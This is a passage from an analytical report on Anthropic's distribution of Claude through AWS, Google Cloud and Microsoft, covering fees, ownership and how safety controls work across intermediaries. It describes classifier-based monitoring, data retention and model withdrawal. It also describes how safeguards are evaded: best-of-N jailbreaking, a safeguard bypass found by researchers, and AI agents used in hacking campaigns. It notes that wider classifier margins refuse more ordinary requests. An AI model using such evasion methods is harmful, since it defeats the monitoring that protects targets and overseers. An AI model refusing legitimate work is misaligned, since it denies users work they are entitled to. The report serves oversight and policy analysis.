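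The cloud company takes on the risk that the machines will sit idle, and charges for it. Ontiveros and colleagues believe that under Anthropic's deal with Amazon, AWS charges a flat infrastructure fee, with further terms once sales pass certain levels. They estimate that Bedrock had an operating margin of about 55% in the first quarter of 2026, and that it brought in only 4% of AWS's revenue but 30% of the growth in AWS's gross profit over the year. Amazon therefore has good reason to promote these sales. These are outside analysts' estimates, and the full contract isn't public.

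Flexibility is worth paying for when demand is hard to predict. In December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a "cone of uncertainty" around how much computing power the company would need, according to Muppidi and Huang's *Future in motion*. When its coding tool Claude Code became popular that year, Anthropic ran short of computing power, limited free use and raised some prices. Anthropic says in its prospectus that demand has consistently exceeded its available computing power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. During such shortages, a cloud company with spare machines can sell Claude to customers Anthropic might otherwise have to turn away.

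Renting computing power at short notice without a distribution deal is costly too. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing power under short-term commitments, which it said cost significantly more than multi-year ones. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic gave this as one of the two main reasons for its operating loss that quarter.

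Anthropic has also signed large long-term contracts with Microsoft (November 2025), Google (March 2026) and Amazon (April 2026), the three cloud companies that sell Claude. The minimum amounts below come from the amended filing of 2 November, and Sean calculated the yearly averages.

| Cloud | Minimum spending | Period | Average per year | If Anthropic wants to spend less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | It pays the difference |
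| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | It pays the difference, and can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach and fails to fix it |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion | It can cancel only if Microsoft breaches the contract, or for blocks of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |

The total is $276.2 billion. Some reports, such as *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026), give a lower total because the October filing put Google's minimum at $114.5 billion. Neither total includes the $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic also expects to pay Google and other suppliers for Google-designed chips between 2028 and 2031.

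These contracts oblige Anthropic to buy computing power but not, as far as is publicly known, to sell Claude through the same companies. Each Bedrock sale would still help Anthropic meet its $110 billion minimum if the infrastructure fee on the sale counted towards it, but public accounts of the contract don't make clear whether it does.

Anthropic also has large sources of computing capacity besides the three clouds. The clouds' minimums make up about 31% of the $895.4 billion it has committed to computing and infrastructure. Another $161.2 billion is for equipment leased from the chipmaker Broadcom, and up to $120.5 billion is for capacity from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Most of these commitments are recent: at the end of 2025, after the clouds' share of sales had already reached 47%, Anthropic's non-cancellable commitments for hosting and computing were $54.6 billion.

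The new capacity will roughly test how much the shortage matters. If customers went to the clouds mainly because Anthropic couldn't serve them itself, the clouds' share of sales should fall as the leased machines start running. If it stays near half, convenience is probably the bigger cause.

### Ownership

All three clouds that sell Claude have also invested in Anthropic. Bloomberg's calculation, carried by Hindustan Times, puts Amazon's stake at about 9%, counting convertible securities and share awards as shares. That figure leaves out $6.2 billion of loans that Amazon could convert into roughly another 11%. An agreed 12% cap on Amazon's stake prevents it from converting all of them, but Amazon can waive the cap. Its shares carry no votes, and it has neither a board seat nor a board observer, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*.

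Google holds at least 6.6%, with a cap of 14.99% that it can also waive. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that each company's stake was worth more than $100 billion at $83 a share, the price at which Anthropic went public in November 2026. Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, were also among six companies that bought $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the offering.

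Reports differ on how much Amazon has invested. Hindustan Times gives about $18 billion invested and up to $15 billion more to come, while Mint gives $13 billion and $20 billion. Both pairs total $33 billion. Amazon pays out its latest financing in blocks of $5 billion, so the most likely explanation is that only Hindustan Times counts one of those blocks as already paid.

Amazon and Google agreed in 2023 to invest a combined $6 billion in Anthropic, which then spent much of the money on their cloud services, according to Muppidi and Huang. Amazon releases its newer funding in blocks as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity, and Google can tie $30 billion of its newer funding to revenue targets, according to contracts filed with Anthropic's prospectus (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets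 in the filed contracts.

As a part-owner of Anthropic, Amazon benefits from every sale of Claude, but by a rough calculation it gains much more when the customer buys through AWS. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about $85 of every $100 in revenue after the cost of serving customers. On a direct sale of $100, Amazon's 9% interest in that $85 is worth a little under $8. If the sale goes through AWS's Bedrock service at the 2025 fee of $16, Amazon collects the fee and has a 9% interest in the remaining $69, for a total of about $22 before anything it earns on the machines.

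Ownership's effect on concentration is hard to measure because every large cloud that sells Claude also owns part of Anthropic, which leaves no comparison case. Clouds may also invest in a provider because its models already sell well on their platforms. Owning part of one provider hasn't stopped clouds from investing in its rivals or selling their models. Amazon now has large investments in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Microsoft sells Claude while remaining a major shareholder in OpenAI.

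### The price of distribution

In 2025, the cloud companies' fees averaged about 16 cents per dollar of sales. They appear to have risen steeply in 2026, though the evidence for this is less direct.

In its filing, Anthropic attributes most of the growth in its sales, marketing and partnership costs from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026 to "a $2.7 billion increase in fees paid to channel partners" (quoted in Haranas, 2026, *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO*). Sales through the clouds in the first half of 2026 were about $7.8 billion, so the increase in fees equals roughly 35 cents per dollar of those sales.

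The $2.7 billion is only the increase in fees, so the total also includes the fees from a year earlier. Those fees were at most $120 million, the whole cost line for the first half of 2025. Adding all of it would raise the result to 36 cents. This is an upper estimate for the cloud companies, because "channel partners" also includes other companies and the filing, as reported, doesn't separate them.

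(The figures are easy to confuse. The whole line for sales, marketing and partnerships was $3.17 billion in the first half of 2026, which Hindustan Times rounds to $3.2 billion and calls fees in its subheading. It also includes advertising, among other things. Haranas gives the $2.7 billion increase as total spending in the headline.)

Anthropic attributes the increase to the growth of its business, but growth alone doesn't explain it if the clouds' terms stayed the same. At 16 cents per dollar, $7.8 billion of cloud sales would have cost about $1.3 billion, less than half of what Anthropic paid its channel partners. Other partners may have received the rest, in which case Anthropic now pays them more than it pays the clouds. The clouds may also have become more expensive. Ontiveros and colleagues describe sales thresholds in the Amazon deal, and Anthropic's sales grew 14-fold in a year.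 If Amazon's share rises once sales pass those thresholds, that growth could have raised it. Anthropic may also now count some of the clouds' charges for machines as partner fees. More than one of these explanations may be true.

OpenAI's deal with Microsoft works differently. Before April 2026, OpenAI received and reported about 20 cents of each dollar customers spent on its models through Azure, according to Futurum Group. Microsoft kept the other 80, but it also ran the models and paid for the machines, so the 80 cents aren't comparable with Anthropic's 16. The table shows how $100 of a customer's spending is divided under each arrangement.

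| Sale | Cloud receives | Provider receives | Who pays for the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude through a cloud, 2025 | $16 in distribution fees | $84 | Anthropic, out of its $84 |
| Claude through a cloud, first half of 2026 | At most about $36 in distribution fees | At least about $64 | Anthropic, unless the fees already cover some of the cost |
| OpenAI's models sold by Microsoft, before 27 April 2026 | About $80 | About $20 | Microsoft |
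| OpenAI's models sold by Microsoft, since 27 April 2026 | $100 | Nothing | Microsoft |

The terms in the last row give OpenAI a reason to move customers away from Azure. OpenAI earns nothing directly when Microsoft sells another dollar of GPT access. When OpenAI sells that dollar of access directly or through Amazon, it keeps what is left after paying Microsoft about 20 cents and Amazon any fee it charges. The payments to Microsoft end in 2030 or when OpenAI reaches the cap. The end of exclusivity may therefore spread OpenAI's sales across clouds more than permission to sell elsewhere would on its own.

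For Anthropic, the fee is worth paying if enough of the clouds' customers wouldn't buy directly. The serving cost was 15 cents per dollar in the first half of 2026. If it is the same on every route, a direct sale leaves Anthropic 85 cents, and a cloud sale with a 16-cent fee leaves 69. If Anthropic stopped selling through the clouds, it would then need to keep 69/85, or 81%, of those customers' spending to be no worse off. With a 35-cent fee, a cloud sale leaves 50 cents, and Anthropic would need to keep only 59%.

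The calculation leaves out the cost of winning those customers directly and assumes that Anthropic has the computing capacity to serve them. While capacity is short, a customer who leaves Bedrock for a direct account may take capacity that another customer would have paid for, in which case even a 35-cent fee can be worth paying.

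## How safety measures pass through an intermediary

A provider that sells through a cloud gives up part of the price and, on some routes, part of its control over safety. In general, the more a measure depends on knowing who the user is and what they have done before, the more the provider needs the intermediary's help. AWS can't run Claude without the refusals that Anthropic trained into it, but to ban a Bedrock customer, Anthropic needs AWS to close the account.

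### Refusals trained into the model

Trained refusals are part of the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, so they go wherever the weights go. To keep them in place, the provider needs only some influence over which version the cloud offers, and it doesn't have to see any prompts or know any customers.

The version matters because refusals vary between model families and even between versions within one family, as AWS tells its public-sector customers. Better training helps only once customers switch to the newer version. If the Dutch insurer has tested its claims software on an older version, it may put off switching for months.

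Microsoft also lets customers train some models further on their own data, which can weaken the models' refusals even when the customer means no harm. OpenAI doesn't see what customers do on Azure, so Microsoft would have to notice the change.

Anthropic supplements trained refusals with other safeguards for its most capable models. Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Much of the safeguarding that makes Fable fit for general sale must therefore run alongside the model, and AWS operates the machines when customers use Fable through Bedrock.

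### Classifiers

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into benign, ambiguous and harmful. A request to look for vulnerabilities in software is ambiguous because both defenders and attackers do this, while a request for a chain of working exploits is harmful. Fable 5's classifiers block ambiguous and harmful requests and, as a safety margin, some that are probably benign.

Anthropic set a wider safety margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so a request that gets slightly past the classifiers will probably still produce a harmless response. The wider margin also means that people doing ordinary work run into more refusals.

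A classifier has to check every request but doesn't have to store any of them, so it can work even for customers with zero data retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that the company's real-time classifiers still apply to all traffic from customers it temporarily exempts from its storage rule.

On Claude Platform on AWS and in Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic runs the model and can install or replace a classifier itself. It can't do this on Bedrock, because AWS keeps each provider's models in separate deployment accounts, which the Bedrock team owns and operates and which providers can't enter. AWS has promised not to share requests, so instead of sending them to Anthropic for checking, it presumably runs classifiers that Anthropic supplies.

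Microsoft uses its own filters on Azure, so when a customer moves there from OpenAI's own service, Microsoft's judgement of what is dangerous replaces OpenAI's, and the two may differ.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its classifiers and monitoring systems may be circumvented, become outdated or be disabled by accident, according to NDTV Profit. Circumvention is a risk however a model is distributed. The other two failures probably become more likely when several companies run the same classifier, because every update has to reach all of them and any of them can misconfigure it.

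### Usage rules

An intermediary can pass on a usage rule just by adding a clause to a contract. A clause in AWS's service terms, which ConductAtlas reproduces, incorporates the terms of every third-party model on Bedrock.

Anthropic's commercial terms also apply on Google Cloud. To use the most capable models from Anthropic or OpenAI, customers there must accept a safety addendum as well, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. One person accepts it for a whole project and confirms that she has authority to bind her organisation. At the Dutch insurer, an administrator might do this once, and the claims handler would never see the document.

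These clauses, called flow-down terms, give the provider someone to hold responsible. The provider doesn't have to control anything except the wording.

But a clause gives the provider no information, so if the handler breaks a rule, Anthropic will find out only if somebody reports the violation or it is detected by another safety measure. Some rules also depend on facts that don't appear in the prompt. For example, Anthropic limits customers on its education terms to educational purposes, but a chemistry question looks the same whether a pupil or someone else typed it.

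Usage policies work best on companies with something to lose, such as a bank, whose lawyers will read them. Someone planning a cyberattack has no reason to care about the policy, so in that case it matters mainly because it gives the provider or the cloud company legal grounds to close the account later.

### Identity checks

To check a customer's identity, a provider needs at least a name, a country and an intended use, and some evidence that they are true. If it can't collect these itself, it has to rely on what the intermediary reports.

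Anthropic has begun to verify the identity of people who use Claude. The research firm Forrester, in *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, expects the checks to deter hackers and make it easier to connect activity to one person, but also to frustrate users and drive some away.

Customers are harder for Anthropic to verify when they buy through a cloud company, because their main account is with that company. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic says in its prospectus that customer verification varies by access channel and that this may limit its ability to stop malicious actors from using its technology. Customers who sign up for Claude Platform on AWS fill in Anthropic's own form, which gives Anthropic more information about them than a Bedrock account does.

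Google Cloud is a documented example of such variation. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets approved customers use certain Claude models for cybersecurity work. Google Cloud still listed the program as unsupported on 25 August 2026, but by 23 November it supported the program and explained how to enrol. The lack of support probably inconvenienced legitimate security teams more than it helped attackers, since customers who couldn't join presumably had to work within the ordinary limits. The danger is greater when a provider sells the less restricted product with weak verification.

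An integrator adds another difficulty because its account can represent thousands of people. OpenAI partly addresses this with a field in its programming interface called the safety identifier, where the integrator can send a stable code for the person behind each request. In its 2025 developer documentation, OpenAI recommended making the code by hashing the person's username or email address, which means scrambling it so that the result is always the same but doesn't reveal the original.

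If OpenAI finds two hundred suspicious requests from one claims app, identifiers let it tell whether they came from one user or two hundred. It can also block one user's identifier and leave the rest of the app running. But OpenAI still doesn't know who the user is, and the identifiers are only as reliable as the integrator's sign-up process. On a cloud platform that doesn't share requests with OpenAI, the identifiers would help only the cloud company.

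### Misuse across sessions and accounts

To find misuse that no single request would reveal, a company needs stored prompts and responses, a way to connect them to one user or group, and usually people to review doubtful cases.

Anthropic's prospectus describes a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that the company detected in September 2025. The group was manipulating Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 targets around the world, NDTV Profit reports. A few of the attempts succeeded. An investigator who sees only one request from a campaign like this may mistake it for routine security work.

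Whether an intermediary could find such a group depends on what it stores and who may read it. In April 2026, AWS still described abuse detection on Bedrock as fully automated, with no human review of prompts or responses. In *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, AWS also promised not to store them. It has since made exceptions for some models. Bedrock now blocks every request to Fable 5 until the customer turns on a setting that lets AWS review the customer's content, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Even with the setting on, AWS doesn't store prompts to older models such as Claude Opus 4.8.

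The table compares the three clouds. The rules for Bedrock date from October 2026 and those for Google Cloud from November. The entry for OpenAI's models in Foundry is based partly on Microsoft documents from 2024 and 2025, including an answer on Microsoft Q&A (2025), so Microsoft may have different rules for newer models. A Google Cloud Master Agreement is a contract that replaces Google's standard online terms, typically for larger customers.

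| Platform and models | What the operator stores | Who reviews it | What the provider can see | Who may opt out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock: OpenAI's GPT models | Traffic that classifiers have flagged, up to 30 days | AWS software | No prompts or responses | Eligible customers, through AWS |
| Bedrock: Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All traffic, up to 30 days | AWS software, then possibly AWS staff for flagged traffic | No prompts or responses | Customers Anthropic considers eligible |
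| Foundry: OpenAI's models | Prompts and responses, up to 30 days | Microsoft software, then Microsoft staff for flagged traffic | No prompts or responses | Managed customers with Microsoft's approval |
| Foundry: Claude | Prompts and responses, typically 7–30 days; at least 30 for covered models | Anthropic | Anthropic runs the model and processes the data | Customers Anthropic considers eligible |
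| Google Cloud: most Gemini models | Suspicious prompts, up to 90 days | Google software, then Google staff | Google is the provider | Customers with a Master Agreement, by default |
| Google Cloud: Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Prompts and responses, up to 30 days, in the customer's own environment | Google software; Google staff only for customers on standard terms | Google is the provider | Customers with a Master Agreement are exempt from human review |
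| Google Cloud: Claude Fable and Mythos | All traffic, up to 30 days | Software from Google and the provider, then Google staff for flagged prompts | Customers must share the data with Anthropic for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Projects the provider approves |
| Google Cloud: GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna | All traffic, up to 30 days | Software from Google and the provider, then Google staff for flagged prompts | Results of automated analysis; Google doesn't state a wider sharing rule for OpenAI | Projects the provider approves |

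The same model can be monitored quite differently depending on which cloud serves it. If the Dutch insurer uses GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged. If it uses Astra on Google Cloud, Google keeps all the traffic. Storage is supposed to help reviewers find misuse that shows up only as a pattern across requests that each seemed harmless, and they can't find that pattern if the cloud has kept none of those requests.

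For Fable 5, the main difference between the cloud platforms is who sees the traffic. Anthropic sees it in Foundry because it runs the model there. It also receives the data from Google Cloud, which says it has a feature for sharing logs with certain model makers. On Bedrock, only AWS sees the traffic. Anthropic could recognise the same group of attackers on its own service, in Foundry and on Google Cloud, but it would depend on AWS to recognise them on Bedrock, which is probably its largest cloud channel.

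If AWS stores the traffic, it can see what a customer does with both Claude and OpenAI's models on Bedrock, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI can't see the customer's use of each other's models. AWS might therefore spot an attacker who uses both more easily than either company could. AWS doesn't say whether it compares a customer's traffic across providers.

Human review is slow and expensive, and cloud providers restrict it for good reasons. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* says that reviewers can open only flagged material. They use secured workstations to look up individual requests, and a manager has to approve their access each time.

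Microsoft concedes that exempting a customer from human review can make detection less accurate. The exempt customers are often large companies with legal departments and security teams, so the average risk may be low. But a large company can also be an integrator with many users of its own, and its exemption covers all of them.

This problem also arises without an intermediary. Google is both the provider and the cloud for most Gemini models, yet it exempts Master Agreement customers from prompt logging by default. It is technically able to monitor these customers but has agreed not to. A provider that took back control of every channel could face the same demands from the same customers.

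### Bans

The company that decides someone has broken the rules may not be the one that can ban them, as the table of routes at the start showed. On Bedrock, AWS can suspend a customer's access to one model or to the whole service. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the company may first email the customer questions about its use of Bedrock, and it can suspend a customer that doesn't reply.

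Google follows a similar procedure. Its staff may ask a customer to explain flagged prompts. If the customer doesn't fix the problem, or if the abuse is severe or repeated, Google can end the customer's access to the AI platform or to all of Google's cloud services. A cloud company can therefore threaten a heavier penalty than Anthropic can. An insurer that loses its Claude account can try another model, but losing its cloud account may also mean losing the machines that run its website and claims system.

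A ban has limited reach because a company can ban only the accounts it recognises. If AWS suspends a customer for misusing Claude, it is allowed, but not required, to tell Anthropic about the customer's use without revealing the content. If AWS says nothing, Anthropic has no reason to turn the same customer away from its own service or to warn Google.

Providers have more trouble banning individual users who get access through an integrator. If a Deloitte employee broke the usage policy, Anthropic would have to ask Deloitte to remove that person, unless Anthropic had identifiers like OpenAI's that let it block a single user. When someone uses an unauthorised reseller, the provider may close the reseller's account without ever learning who the user was.

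Anthropic says its enforcement systems still apply to all traffic from covered models, including traffic that nobody stores. On Bedrock, that must mean AWS does much of the enforcement.

### Updates and withdrawal

When someone finds a weakness after a model's release, the provider can update the safeguards or withdraw the model. Anthropic did both with Fable 5 in June 2026. Either change has to reach every company that runs a copy.

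Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, both in the United States and abroad. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Using their method, they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

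Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It later said that many less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion. It also said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

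All the main sales channels apparently lost Fable 5 together. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) reports that Bedrock, Claude Platform on AWS, Foundry and the coding tool GitHub Copilot lost the model at the same time, and that sessions already running began to fail. "At the same time" could mean within minutes or within hours. Tech Jacks Solutions lists the affected channels as Anthropic's own interface, Bedrock, Google Cloud and Foundry, but cautions that the list comes only from Anthropic.

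Anthropic decided to suspend the model and describes the suspension as its own act. It could carry this out itself in Foundry and on Claude Platform on AWS, where it runs the model. On Bedrock, AWS almost certainly had to do it, because Anthropic can't enter the accounts where the model runs. Integrators such as GitHub had no choice, because once the companies running the model stopped responding to requests, it disappeared from every product built on it. Unlike a usage rule, a withdrawal reaches end users without the cooperation of anyone further down the chain.

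The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July and promised to restore it on the three clouds as quickly as possible. Cloud customers got it back soon afterwards. Anthropic also runs Claude in Foundry, so differences in who ran the model don't fully explain the delay.

The new safeguard was a classifier that Anthropic trained during those weeks. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during everyday coding. Anthropic brought the model back only after the update was ready, so the episode doesn't show how quickly an update reaches Bedrock while a model is in use.

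Speed would matter more with a worse flaw. Anthropic is drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate each one on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to use
- how easily others could find it

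For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start putting provisional defences in place as soon as it confirms the severity. On Bedrock, how quickly it can do this depends on how quickly AWS installs them.

The suspension is good evidence that a provider and its clouds can withdraw a model quickly when they all want to, but weaker evidence of what would happen if a cloud disagreed. A government order backed the withdrawal, and Amazon's own researchers had found the problem. The model had been on sale for three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it, and they could use Opus 4.8 instead. If Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw a model that had been earning both companies money for a year, because of a risk that AWS doubted, AWS might respond more slowly.

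The withdrawal was also much broader than the order. The government wanted to exclude foreign nationals, but Anthropic excluded everyone because it couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals. It couldn't tell on its own services either, so the cloud providers didn't cause the problem, though selling through them would make such a check harder. An American hospital that buys Claude through Bedrock knows which of its doctors are foreign nationals, but AWS probably doesn't, and Anthropic knows even less. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now need controls based on users' nationality.

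Mythos 5 became available again on 26 June, when the government approved access for a set of US organisations, four days before it lifted the controls. This was possible because Anthropic sold Mythos only to partners it had approved individually. Unless a provider knows who its customers are, it may have to withdraw a model from all of them instead of only some.

Such a broad withdrawal disrupts customers' work, which makes it harder to use as a safety measure. Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the automation company Avantra, told the trade publication ITPro that teams that had planned for any model to become unavailable overnight barely noticed the suspension, while everyone else had to scramble (*What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, 2026). The article also cites a poll of 500 US executives by the automation company Zapier, in which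 47% said that their business would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off service the next day.

Anthropic expects it may have to do this again. It warns in its prospectus that dangerous abilities may be discovered only after release and force it to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). The expense would be smaller if customers could switch easily. The US Department of War had fallen out with Anthropic over the military use of Claude. During the suspension, the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models and would no longer depend on a single provider, Fortune (2026) reported.

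## Anthropic's 30-day retention rule across three clouds

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and stopped offering zero data retention for models at that level of capability. Every prompt and response now had to be stored for at least 30 days. Anthropic wrote on its help page that day that "these policies follow the model," so the requirement applied whether customers bought from Anthropic directly or through Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry.

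Anthropic designates a model as covered when its abilities in areas such as software engineering or cybersecurity go well beyond those of earlier models and make misuse more dangerous. In November, Anthropic listed six covered models, three versions each of Fable and Mythos. The previous terms continued to apply to older models such as Opus 4.8.

Most Claude users would have noticed no difference, because Anthropic already stored consumers' conversations. The rule affected organisations with zero-retention agreements, under which nobody stored their conversations. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that the rule overrode those existing agreements. TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* reports that Anthropic could also keep content for up to two years if its safety systems had flagged it.

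### Why a provider would want a month of traffic

Under zero data retention, a classifier can evaluate only one request at a time. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of what this misses, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. The company's own security staff might ask either question, but together they look more like preparation for a break-in. The classifier can't compare the two because the first is no longer available when the second arrives.

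An attacker can also defeat a check that has no memory by trying many variations of a forbidden prompt, a method known as best-of-N jailbreaking. Suppose each variation has a 0.5% chance of getting through. A single attempt will almost certainly fail, but the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%. Even with zero data retention, a provider could detect a burst of 300 in an hour by counting blocked requests without keeping their text. Attempts spread over three weeks and several accounts are much harder to spot unless someone can see how similar the prompts are.

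Stolen credentials pose a similar problem. When a thief uses an insurer's access key, each request looks ordinary on its own, and only a comparison with the insurer's usual traffic reveals the theft. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

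These examples are good reasons to store traffic for some time, but not for 30 days in particular. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic argues only for "a meaningful period of time". A month of logs might not cover all of a slow attack, while a longer period would expose more of the customer's data if someone broke into the storage.

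### What cloud customers had been promised

Before June, AWS's promise that Bedrock "never shares your data with model providers" held for every Claude model. That promise helped Bedrock pass customers' legal and security reviews, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*.

Suppose the Dutch insurer runs its claims software on Bedrock and its engineers want to switch to Fable 5. Under the terms AWS published in June, the medical reports in its prompts would become available to Anthropic. Chris Farris, writing for Securosis, argued that this made Anthropic a sub-processor, another company that handles personal data on the customer's behalf. The insurer would have to amend its data-processing contracts, update its list of sub-processors and check again that it had a legal basis for each use.

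Farris also worried that the US government could obtain the data from Anthropic under the CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. European customers already faced that risk on Bedrock because AWS is also American, but the new rule added a second company that might receive such a demand.

InfoQ quotes a practitioner in Germany who called the change "a deal breaker". It also quotes one who handles health data and is required by American law to have a special contract with any company that receives patients' records. He had one with AWS but not with Anthropic, and didn't know whether he could get one for use through Bedrock.

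Some of the anger was about how AWS introduced the change, which it did without notifying security teams. Anyone with the right key could change the setting for a whole account with one command, and Bedrock's web console didn't show it. AWS's announcement explained how to turn sharing on, but according to Farris, the instructions for blocking it across a company came later, in an unannounced part of the documentation. AWS afterwards advised customers to keep Fable 5 in a separate project so their other work could stay under zero data retention.

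### The change on Bedrock

Bedrock blocks a request unless the model accepts the customer's retention setting. In June, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 accepted only provider_data_share, which let AWS store prompts and responses and share them with the provider. In its launch announcement, AWS said Anthropic required human review as well as storage, and warned customers that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary".

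The setting left the terms of older models unchanged. When a classifier stopped a request to Fable and the customer sent it to Opus 4.8 instead, Opus's terms applied, and AWS neither stored the answer nor shared it with Anthropic. A reviewer might therefore see a suspicious question but not the answer the customer received.

Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, required a different setting, aws_review, under which AWS keeps the data inside its own boundary and Amazon staff do the human review. AWS told customers that Fable 5.1 did not require sharing data with the model provider. By October, AWS had moved Fable 5 to the same terms and labelled provider_data_share "legacy". Customers who had already chosen the old setting could leave it on, but AWS said it no longer caused any sharing.

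The change therefore happened between 16 June, when AWS's documentation still required sharing, and 1 September. AWS hasn't published an exact date. The export controls kept Fable 5 off the market from 12 June until early July. Its return would have been a convenient time to change the terms, but there is no direct evidence that AWS did so then.

Anthropic's help pages say that data retained through Bedrock "stays in AWS", which seems to contradict AWS's June terms. Farris noticed the conflict in the week of the launch and suggested that both companies could be right if the files sit in AWS storage and Anthropic's software and a few approved reviewers read them there.

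The history of Anthropic's page supports his reading. Farris found the statement there in June, and Anthropic kept it in the July update and after AWS had taken over the review. If the statement was accurate throughout, it describes where the data is stored, not who may read it.

There has been no conflict since September, because AWS both stores and reviews the data. AWS's documents are the better guide to what customers agreed to over the summer, because they set out the permission each customer had to give. They don't establish that anyone at Anthropic read a prompt from Bedrock, and AWS's later statement that it doesn't share content "today" doesn't settle whether anyone did in June. The traffic in doubt covers only three days in June and, at most, the two months between Fable 5's return and the release of Fable 5.1.

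### Google Cloud, Foundry and Copilot

Anthropic says that data retained through Google Cloud stays with Google, but Google's terms require customers to share data from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with Anthropic. This resembles the conflict at AWS, except that Google's sharing requirement was still in place in late 2026. The requirement may be left over from the original rule, since it names only the two models released in June.

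A customer on Google Cloud can also choose which company handles the data. By December, Anthropic's *API and data retention* distinguished between a version of Claude there that Google manages and one that Anthropic manages. The company that manages each version is its data processor, and the Anthropic-managed version follows the same retention policy as Anthropic's direct service. This choice resembles the one between Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS. Changing the processor does not remove the storage requirement for covered models on either cloud.

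Anthropic had less to negotiate in Foundry, where it already ran Claude and processed the data. Foundry customers set retention separately for each Azure subscription, the unit Microsoft uses to group a customer's services and bills. A customer with zero data retention had to open another subscription to use Fable.

Microsoft also sold Fable 5 through GitHub Copilot, its coding tool, but told its own employees not to use the model in the internal version of Copilot. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Tells Employees To Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, which credits The Verge with the story, reports that employees could still use Claude models with zero data retention. According to TechRadar, the restriction applied while Microsoft's legal and compliance teams reviewed how Anthropic handled the data.

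Microsoft was thus selling a model on storage terms that it had not yet accepted for its own staff, though each customer could decide for itself whether to accept them. Microsoft objected as a user of the model, but there is no public sign that it used its influence as a seller by making its sales of Fable conditional on a change in the rule. It is also unclear how Copilot stored its own customers' prompts at the time.

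### OpenAI's offer

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic wrote that the rule would be unpopular with customers and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". But it called the rule essential for detecting attacks that span several requests.

OpenAI didn't adopt a similar rule. On 19 August, about a week after the risk report, it announced Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The system looks for patterns across related interactions while the customer keeps the prompts and responses on its own infrastructure. OpenAI was also developing a version that would store the content on OpenAI's machines, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

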